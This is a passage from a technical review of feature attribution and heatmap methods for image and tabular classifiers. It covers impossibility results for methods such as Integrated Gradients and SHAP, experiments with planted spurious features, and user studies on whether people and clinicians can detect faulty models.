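This problem also occurs in ordinary models. Many health risks are U-shaped, because both too little and too much of something are dangerous. If the risk is $f = x^2$, with 0 as the healthy middle and the same baseline as before, a patient at 0.1 has a risk of 0.01 against an average of about 0.33. The attribution is therefore about −0.32, which correctly indicates that this patient is safer than average. A doctor could easily take it to mean that a higher value would be protective, but the slope is +0.2, so raising the value increases the risk.

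Changing the comparison group can also flip the sign of an attribution while the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the score $g = x_1 - x_2^2$ for a person with the features (16, 4). The second feature contributes −16 to the score. If other people's values lie evenly between 2 and 5, the average contribution is −13 and the Shapley value is −3. If they lie evenly between 2 and 8, the average is −28 and the Shapley value is +12. In both cases the slope at 4 is −8, so lowering the feature would raise this person's score.

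### Networks trained in the ordinary way

The proof allows someone to reshape the model at will, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on recourse and spurious features with five tabular and three image data sets. They retrained the network ten times for each data set and examined 20 examples each time. Neither Integrated Gradients nor SHAP reliably beat guessing across these tasks, so the problem also occurs in models produced by ordinary training.

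These experiments can't show how often a given method will mislead people in a hospital. If each pair of network and example supplies one answer, there are 200 answers per data set, and guessing would score anywhere from about 43% to 57%, so a small real advantage would be hard to detect. Performance will also depend on the size of the change to the input, because a network may respond differently to a slight darkening than to a large one.

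In such an experiment, researchers check a method's answer by changing the input and running the network again. A developer with access to the model can do this without computing an attribution first.

### The gradient and direct queries

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one, however the models behave beyond 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds for sufficiently small changes in the input, which follows from the definition of a derivative.

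The gradient can also fail to predict the effect of larger changes. The function $f = x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.15)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.1$, but its output peaks at $x = 0.15$ and falls to 0.05 at $x = 0.2$. Someone who relied on the gradient and increased $x$ from 0.1 to 0.2 to raise the output would instead halve it.

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) considers the theorem from the perspective of scientists who want to know what would change a forecast. In its small example, the gradient is (1, −1), the input is (1, −1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1), which correctly credits each feature with +1 of the output. But moving the input in the direction (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged. The paper instead describes the model by directions in the input space, where the relevant one is (1, −1). In a model this simple,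 dividing each attribution by the feature's value also recovers that direction, so the example is better evidence that people can misread an attribution than that the attribution loses information.

Evaluating the model on changed inputs avoids the problem. One extra evaluation shows whether raising a feature by 0.1 raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the task is stated exactly, evaluating the model many times can outperform complicated attribution methods. The researchers who pasted a copyright tag onto an image of a sports car were testing a model this way.

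Some questions take more queries, such as what share of a certain set of changes raises the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 random changes are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. Bilodeau and colleagues work through an example with 20,000 evaluations, which would take little computing for a model that reads tables but far more for a large image network.

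Random queries are poor at finding rare exceptions. If one change in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, 20,000 random queries will miss every such change 82% of the time. Covering the whole range with a grid of evaluations is infeasible when there are many features. If the output can change at most ten times as fast as a feature, 101 evenly spaced evaluations determine the output to within 0.01 over a range 0.2 wide. Doing the same for three features together takes more than a million evaluations, and a photograph can have 150,528 features.

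*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses model queries to explain adverse decisions to the people who receive them. For each feature, the method runs the model on every value the person could reach and reports the share that leads to the desired outcome. For example, if an applicant with three loans could reduce them to two, one or none, and the model would approve the last two cases, the feature would score ⅔. The method changes only one feature at a time, so a feature scores zero if changing it alone would never help, even if changing it along with another feature would. But the score can be read literally, unlike a Shapley value used as advice.

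Querying is limited because somebody has to choose how to change the input. This is fairly easy for a loan application, but for an X-ray it means producing a realistic picture of the same chest with a denser shadow, which is as hard as finding a fair replacement in a removal test. A developer also won't query a feature that nobody has noticed, as with the copyright tag, but a heatmap can still help reveal such a feature.

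### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a demanding guarantee, that a test will work for every model in the class. A test's average accuracy depends on which models are common. In the one-feature example, suppose rising and falling models are equally common and *c* is equally likely to take any value between −16 and 16. The attributions then range from −0.9 to 1.1 for rising models and from −1.1 to 0.9 for falling ones, and even the best test is right only 55% of the time. If *c* stays between −1.6 and 1.6, the attributions range from 0 to 0.2 for rising models and from −0.2 to 0 for falling ones, so their sign gives the right answer essentially every time.

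An attribution can be a good guide to how the output changes with the input where models vary little far from the input compared with near it. A developer could check whether this condition holds for a particular type of network and task, but the finding wouldn't automatically apply to another task. A heatmap of one prediction doesn't show whether the condition holds.

The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features according to the values of the known ones. Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model ignores because that feature is correlated with one the model uses, so the general proof doesn't apply to it. With only one feature, though, the two versions of SHAP are identical, so both give misleading results in the example above. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or Grad-CAM either, but this isn't evidence that they do better.

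If a model ignores a feature completely, Integrated Gradients gives that feature zero. *Null importance* (2026) proves this and sets out which importance measures have this property. An exact nonzero attribution therefore shows that the output depends on the feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. It doesn't show the direction of the dependence, or whether it is strong near the input. A zero attribution doesn't rule out that a model depends on a suspected spurious feature, since both models in the middle row of the table depend on the feature everywhere and its attribution is still zero.

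The theorem concerns what people can infer from a method that is both complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients is. Some summaries instead describe it as a conflict between desiderata. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no method can simultaneously satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does give a computer-checked proof of such a conflict, but it concerns the ranking of features that carry overlapping information.

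Practitioners sometimes answer theoretical criticism by saying that every tool is imperfect. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until someone has defined exactly what they measure. It accepts theoretical criticism mostly as guidance for future research. This is a reasonable defence of exploring a model with SHAP, but a weaker answer to Bilodeau and colleagues, who define a task first and show that the attribution may not help with it.

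### Whether the axioms are the problem

One response to this result is to give up completeness or linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They first show that if a model uses only the feature $x_j$, completeness and the rule that ignored features get zero force the attribution of $x_j$ to be $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. The impossibility proof uses the same fact, because the second term depends on what the model does far from the input.

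For smooth models in general, they show that adding linearity gives

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $x_0$ is any chosen point. If the attribution also changes only in proportion to changes in the model's output, the remainder is at most $L_x d M / 2$. Here *d* is the number of features, *M* is the model's greatest curvature and $L_x$ measures how strongly the attribution reacts to changes in the model. When the curvature is zero, every method that satisfies the axioms reduces to gradient times input, measured from the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that such methods may therefore share its faults, including its resemblance to an edge detector.

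That suggestion is speculative for the networks people use. A ReLU network has kinks where its slope jumps, and a smooth approximation must bend more sharply at a kink the more closely it fits the network there. *M* then grows without limit, so the bound no longer keeps the remainder small.

Their alternative drops completeness and keeps linearity, along with a continuity condition. They begin with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, decide what attribution each should get, and add these up to approximate any continuous model. With one natural choice for two features between 0 and 1, the result is

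$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy$$

which is the model's average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second varies. They also show that every method satisfying their two conditions amounts to some weighted sum of the model's outputs, with weights that may be negative.

This framework shows what an attribution averages over, but it doesn't help predict the effect of changing the input. At $x_1 = 0.1$, the rising model $f = x_1$ and the falling model $f = 0.2 - x_1$ both get $\phi_1 = 0.1$. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that gives up completeness, but such a method can still fail to predict the effect of a change. Taimeskhanov and Garreau read the theorem as a warning that, under very general assumptions, a large attribution doesn't establish that a feature is important.

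### Assumptions that would make the inference reliable

The other response is to assume more about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues work out which assumptions are enough. They imagine a user who knows what class of models the model belongs to and what it predicts for one input. An explanation counts as informative if it sometimes lets the user rule out a previously possible pattern of predictions on other, randomly drawn inputs.

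| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Gradient | any polynomial | a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
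| SHAP | a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | (no result given) |

These results also cover the gradient, which the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not, because a function can have any slope at a single point and a different slope immediately after it. In the last row, SHAP recovers exactly what each one-feature tree contributes at the input, relative to the average, but the tree may contribute something entirely different at the feature's next value.

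Günther and colleagues also examine counterfactual explanations, which present a similar input that gets a different label. If this is the closest such input, it is informative even for very complex models, because every closer input must have the original label. Practical software searches for a close example without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so the user learns the label of only that one point.

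Being informative is a low standard. An explanation meets it by restricting the model's behaviour in a tiny region around the input, and Günther and colleagues call it necessary but by no means sufficient. A calculation for Integrated Gradients shows how much an assumption about curvature would buy. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input then gives

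$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) - \frac{\phi_j}{x_j - x'_j} \right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline gives an estimate of the slope, and the left side is the error in that estimate. If the estimate is larger in absolute value than the right side, its sign must be correct. With one feature, a baseline 0.1 away and $\beta = 2$, an estimate above 0.1 is enough to guarantee the sign.

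For photographs the bound is nearly useless. A mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, is about 194 away from a black baseline, because the small differences in 150,528 numbers add up. The estimated slope for a single pixel would have to exceed 97 times $\beta$ for the bound to be useful. A baseline much closer to the picture would tighten the bound, but the attribution would then cover only the difference between two similar pictures.

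Knowing in advance that a feature can push the output in only one direction would help more. If a bank has built its model so that the score can only rise or only fall as income increases, and the baseline is a single lower income, the sign of a nonzero Integrated Gradients value shows whether the score rises or falls. In the earlier example, which averaged over many baselines, even this constraint wasn't enough. Developers can impose such constraints on named features like income, but it is hard to say how a diagnosis should change as one pixel gets brighter.

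An ordinary ReLU network doesn't satisfy the smoothness condition, because its gradient jumps at every kink. Günther and colleagues, who prove their results for tabular data and leave images to later work, show that it is also enough for the gradient to be stable around the input. Between kinks a ReLU network is exactly linear, so its gradient correctly predicts the effect of any change that doesn't cross one. To use this, a developer has to find the distance to the nearest kink, either from the network's weights or by evaluating the network at nearby inputs.

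## Whether people can find unsuspected faults with heatmaps

Heatmaps drew attention to the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but we can't infer from that success how often people looking at heatmaps would notice a fault that nobody had mentioned. To measure this, researchers need networks with faults that the researchers know about but the people inspecting the networks don't.

### Networks with planted faults

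Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such networks in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. Their networks graded knee arthritis, sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, or recognised ten breeds of dog. For each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of the pre-puberty group.

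A network trained on altered images might still ignore the alteration, so the team tested each one. They took images that had no artefact and that the network assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and measured how often the network's answer changed to the altered class. They counted a network as faulty if this share exceeded 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. These cut-offs exclude networks that rely only partly on an artefact, which may be the more common case outside the laboratory.

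The team then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity score. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They used three kinds of measure:

- **Known fault:** how closely a faulty network's map of an image with the artefact matches the true explanation, a map that marks only the artefact. Higher is better.
- **Unknown fault:** how similar the maps of a faulty and a normal network are on clean images. If they look alike, someone who sees only clean images has no warning.
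- **False alarm:** how closely a normal network's map of an image with the artefact matches the faulty network's map, or the true explanation of the faulty network. Lower is better.

The table gives the results for bone age.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
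| False alarm, against the faulty network's map | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the true explanation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Known blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Someone who already suspects the tag can therefore use a heatmap to check, provided they choose images that contain the tag and explain the score for the class that the tag predicts. The same check fails for the blur, even when the person knows about it, because a blurred background has no outline of its own for a heatmap to show.

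The false alarms make heatmaps less reliable even for checking whether a network uses a known tag. Normal networks did not rely on the tag, yet their maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map that marks only the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the true explanation better (0.76) than those of faulty networks (0.71).

SSIM may exaggerate this problem. The true explanation is blank everywhere except at the tag, and SSIM treats two blank patches as identical, so any mostly blank map gets a fairly high score. A fairer test would measure how much attribution falls on the artefact.

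### Marks that stand out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained some networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, others on data in which half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and others on photographs without it. Only the first group could use the watermark to tell the animals apart. These networks relied on it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer predicted the animal.

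The researchers then made heatmaps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice as much attribution per pixel as the average for the whole image, however they had trained the network. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. When they compared only the networks that could use the watermark with those that had seen it equally often on both animals, the difference in training explained 2% or 3% of the variation.

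Reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, left the pictures unchanged. But it made some methods give the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect how much a mark stands out, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the one with the horse tag.

This somewhat weakens the heatmap as evidence in the horse study, but not the edits, because cutting out the tag changed the network's answer and no property of LRP could cause that. The watermark experiment also has limits. The researchers took absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against an animal. The networks that had never seen a watermark also did slightly worse when half the test images had one (an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did influence their answers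 a little, and a faithful heatmap could have marked it. The experiment still suggests that someone who investigates every conspicuous mark in a heatmap will find that many are harmless.

### Having no normal network to compare with

The figures for unknown faults are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the tag when nobody suspects it. But for three of the four methods, the faulty network's maps of clean hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 to the normal network's, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. That difference might be a sign of the fault.

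An engineer couldn't see this difference, because it appears only when the two maps are compared. The engineer has maps from only one network and doesn't know what a sound network's maps would look like. Training a second network on the same images wouldn't help, since it would probably learn to use the tag too. A network trained on another hospital's images might be a better reference, but its maps could differ for many harmless reasons.

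The difference may not come from the fault. Two normal networks that start from different random weights can also produce different gradient maps, especially if the maps are noisy. The paper compares faulty networks with normal ones but doesn't report how similar normal networks' maps are to one another. The maps of clean images would contain a strong warning if that similarity were 0.8, but none if it were also about 0.37.

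*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares attributions more systematically. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ across sets of three models. This gives a result for a whole data set instead of a viewer's impression, but someone still has to supply suitable models to compare.

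### A trained classifier as the judge

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested directly whether explanations contain signs that a model is faulty. They replaced the human viewer with a second network, whose only task was to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty model or a normal one.

For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The judge learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind. They tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 models, using new images, so it couldn't succeed by memorising particular models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the judge's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

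Accuracy has a theoretical basis here. If the judge is as good as possible, its average error in bits (its cross-entropy loss) is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two groups of explanations are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real judges fell short of this ideal and their losses were unstable, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

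They made their heatmaps with Integrated Gradients. They also tested influential examples (the training images that most affected a prediction) and concept extraction (which predicts from a model's activations which concepts are present). The images came from two datasets, dSprites, which contains flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which contains rendered solid objects.

| Images and artefact | Heatmaps, all images | Heatmaps, clean images of other classes | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
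|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The second column of scores is the most surprising. It covers images that had no artefact and belonged to classes the artefact didn't predict, yet for 3dshapes the judge almost always recognised the faulty models. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps for these images that would alert a person. They suggest that learning a shortcut for one class also changes the features a model uses for the others.

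This shows that heatmaps of clean images can contain a detectable trace of a fault, so the low similarities in the bone-age experiment might have reflected the fault too. It also shows that an SSIM value means little without a reference. In a check with artificial explanations, random maps scored 0.996 on the unknown-fault measure and ideal maps scored 0.991, but the judge's accuracy was 0.51 for random maps and 0.82 for ideal ones.

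However, the judge learned from 70 models labelled as having exactly the fault it later had to detect, an advantage no engineer has. To repeat this, a hospital would have to train dozens of networks with the fault, which requires knowing what the fault is. The published scores don't show whether a judge trained on squares would also recognise models that relied on stripes or noise, which would make it much more useful. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays.

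### What 200 people decided

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training images, results from a concept activation method called TCAV, or only the model's predictions.

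Concept activation measures whether a model's score for a class responds to an idea that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The user collects images that contain the tag and images that don't, and runs both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, a simple linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The method then calculates, for an ordinary image,

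$$s = \nabla_h f_c(h) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations and $f_c$ is the score for class *c*. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "tag" would raise the score. The usual TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $s$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for the wrist, with activation $h_1$, and one for the tag, with activation $h_2$, and the class score is $h_1 + 3h_2$. The tag's vector is (0, 1), so the score's sensitivity to the tag is 3. The wrist's vector is (1, 0), so its sensitivity to the wrist is 1. A sound model with the score $h_1$ has a sensitivity of 1 to the wrist and 0 to the tag. A user can therefore find the fault by testing the tag but not by testing only the wrist, because both models are equally sensitive to the wrist.

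The same thing happened with the bone-age networks. A radiologist annotated parts of the hand, such as the wrist and finger joints, for use as concepts, but their TCAV scores didn't reveal that anything was wrong. TCAV did detect reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, though not on the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. A variant called ACE finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

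The table gives the participants' median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had no warning didn't clearly reject the faulty model, whichever type of explanation they were given. Among participants who were warned, only the TCAV group gave the model a median rating below the midpoint.

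The heatmaps did seem to make people hesitate, however. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a 3, a statistically significant effect. A rating of 3 doesn't stop a model from going into use, but it might lead a careful team to investigate. One-point differences between medians deserve caution, though, since participants who were warned but saw no explanations preferred the faulty model to the normal one.

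Influential training images could even make a faulty model look better. A common check is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. Faulty networks passed this check more often than normal ones because they had learned to group tagged images together, and all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

### Predicting what a network will answer

A person who understands a network should be able to predict its mistakes. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, LRP maps raised the share of correct predictions by less than six percentage points. The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs and outlines, made up 83.9% of the lists with maps and 54.6% without. People who saw maps mentioned background and colour less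 often.

That shift could make some faults harder to find. Blur, lighting and contrast can affect a whole image, so a heatmap can't mark where they are, and people focused on legs and ears may stop considering them as causes.

Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The researchers had not designed the study to compare types of answer, so these figures are only suggestive. People who assume that a network is right will overlook its errors, which are the cases that matter for validation.

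Poor heatmaps might have caused these results, so Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how accurate the heatmaps were in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a particular section contained a peak or a valley. Each heatmap marked a section that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

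People with perfect maps predicted the answers correctly 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. People with perfect maps fell into two groups, one that predicted well and one that scored close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect maps could name the rule. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, 12 named it.

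Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% said they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of the group with 55% overlap, although both groups' predictions were barely better than guesses. The curves were deliberately unfamiliar, and a radiologist would bring knowledge that these participants lacked. But the rule was much simpler than anything an image classifier computes, and most participants couldn't work it out from a faithful heatmap.

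A bad map can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict the decisions of classifiers, including one with a planted bias in telling huskies from wolves. One group received maps of whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier, and predicted the decisions less well than people who had no maps.

### Clinicians with a biased model

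The test closest to medical practice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

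Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each type of assistance.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost because of the biased model, and this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

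The fault was obvious in the maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and in one example the marked areas lay outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so most had no reason to treat a strange map as a warning.

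These clinicians were diagnosing patients, and each saw only three cases with biased predictions. An engineer who inspected hundreds of heatmaps before approving the model might well notice that they repeatedly highlighted bone. The study is strong evidence against relying on doctors to catch a faulty model during their work, but weaker evidence about whether an inspection before use would catch it.

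Studies from 2025 and 2026 haven't changed this conclusion, mostly because they measure other things. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps were sufficient and whether the maps made them trust the model. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people guessed which class a map was explaining. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) usefully separates predicting a model's decision from recognising the bird in the picture, which people can do without understanding the model. *DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people can find unsuspected faults, because its 100 participants judged explanations of models with and without a planted gender bias. But the explanations were written reports, and the question asked about bias.

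*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the study measured how accurately the surgeons diagnosed the scans, not whether they could find faults in the AI.

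### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would ask auditors to decide whether to approve a trained classifier, as a hospital would need to. Each auditor would have several days with the classifier, its test results and a large set of images. Some classifiers would be sound. Others would have a planted fault that didn't lower accuracy on the test set, and the researchers would confirm each fault by editing images. The auditors would know that faults were possible but not how many classifiers had one or what to look for.

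Auditors would be randomly assigned to groups with different tools. One group would work without explanations, another would have heatmaps of the classifier being audited, and a third would have heatmaps of a different classifier. The third group is necessary because any heatmap might make people study the images more carefully. A fourth group could examine the network's components. Everyone could edit images and rerun the classifier, since heatmaps have been most useful when combined with such tests.

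Auditors would have to name a fault and demonstrate it with an edit to be credited with finding it. The trial would also record how often they rejected sound classifiers. Each group would need about 90 audits of faulty classifiers to have the usual 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the share of faults found rose from 30% to 50%. Some faulty classifiers should come with maps that show the fault accurately and others with maps that don't. Baer and colleagues suggested that a future study could vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, as this design does. In their own study, the simulated AI was always right.

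Such a trial would also show how much passing an inspection lowers the chance that a classifier is faulty. Suppose one classifier in ten is faulty, and auditors with heatmaps catch half of the faulty ones and wrongly reject a fifth of the sound ones. About 6.5% of the classifiers they approve would then be faulty, compared with 10% before the inspection. If they caught nine out of ten faulty classifiers, the figure would be 1.4%.

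The result would depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Tags and stripes are easy to add and see, while blur, patient positioning and age don't show up as a single mark. So the trial should include many kinds of fault, preferably copied from classifiers that have failed in real use, and report a separate detection rate for each kind.

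## Whether many local explanations add up to a global account

An auditor who has inspected hundreds of heatmaps still has to judge the whole model from them. This is easy for a function that returns the larger of two numbers. It has only two linear pieces, so one gradient from each, plus the boundary between them, describes the whole function. A ReLU network is also made of linear pieces, but each piece belongs to a different pattern of active and inactive neurons, and thirty neurons allow up to about a billion patterns. Researchers can't collect an explanation for every piece, so they summarize a sample.

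### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to avoid reading heatmaps one at a time. It sorts the maps for a class into groups, so that a person has to inspect only a few from each:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, which makes maps of differently shaped photographs comparable.
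3. Link each map to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Look for separate groups in the resulting graph by calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes it.
5. Inspect the maps and photographs in each group.

The matrix in the fourth step is the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, and *D* has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. If six maps form two groups of three, and each map is linked only to the other two in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The large gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups despite the added link. SpRAy uses a rescaled version of this matrix so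 that classes of different sizes are comparable.

The Fisher vector model's heatmaps of horse photographs fell into four clusters. One marked the horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other signs of show jumping, and two marked the copyright tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, or the neural network's heatmaps of them, they found only one main group. The four clusters therefore came from how the Fisher vector model used the photographs.

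Heatmaps also helped clarify whether both models relied on hurdles to recognise horses, which test scores had left open. Both seemed to do better on horse photographs with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump look tall and narrow, and that pose may simply have been easy for the network to recognise. The researchers didn't test this by editing out the hurdles.

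### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy's most useful discovery was that the neural network, which had looked sound on horses, wrongly used the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square images, so its developers filled the gaps around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this often produced smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used these bands. SpRAy's analysis of aeroplanes then showed several unusually large gaps between eigenvalues, and one small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom borders.

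To test this, the researchers made the photographs square in five other ways, including cropping, mirroring the picture at its edges, and filling the gaps with sky blue or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, noise the most and sky blue the least. A border might lower a score simply because it is unfamiliar, so the results for photographs without aeroplanes are more convincing. Plain borders raised the aeroplane score for these photographs, and raised it more for landscape ones, where the padding goes at the top and bottom.

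This is good evidence for a general claim about reliance, although the network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by other features. It also shows that clustering can expose a fault that people miss when they read the maps one by one. But a person had to notice that the cluster was suspicious, and nobody knows how many other faults the method missed.

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so its clusters depend more on where relevance falls than on what the image shows there. In the horse results, a single shortcut produced two clusters because the tag landed in different cells in portrait and landscape photographs. A tag whose position varied from one photograph to the next might produce many small clusters or none. Different features can also end up in the same cluster, because maps that mark the centre of the frame look alike whether the centre contains a horse's head or a fence.

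### Averaging over named parts of the picture

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, respond to this weakness by grouping attributions by name instead of position. A second network divides each photograph into labelled segments, such as "eyes" or "mane". For a segment containing the set of pixels *M*, the method records the size of the average attribution,

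$$\bar{a} = \left| \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \phi_p \right|$$

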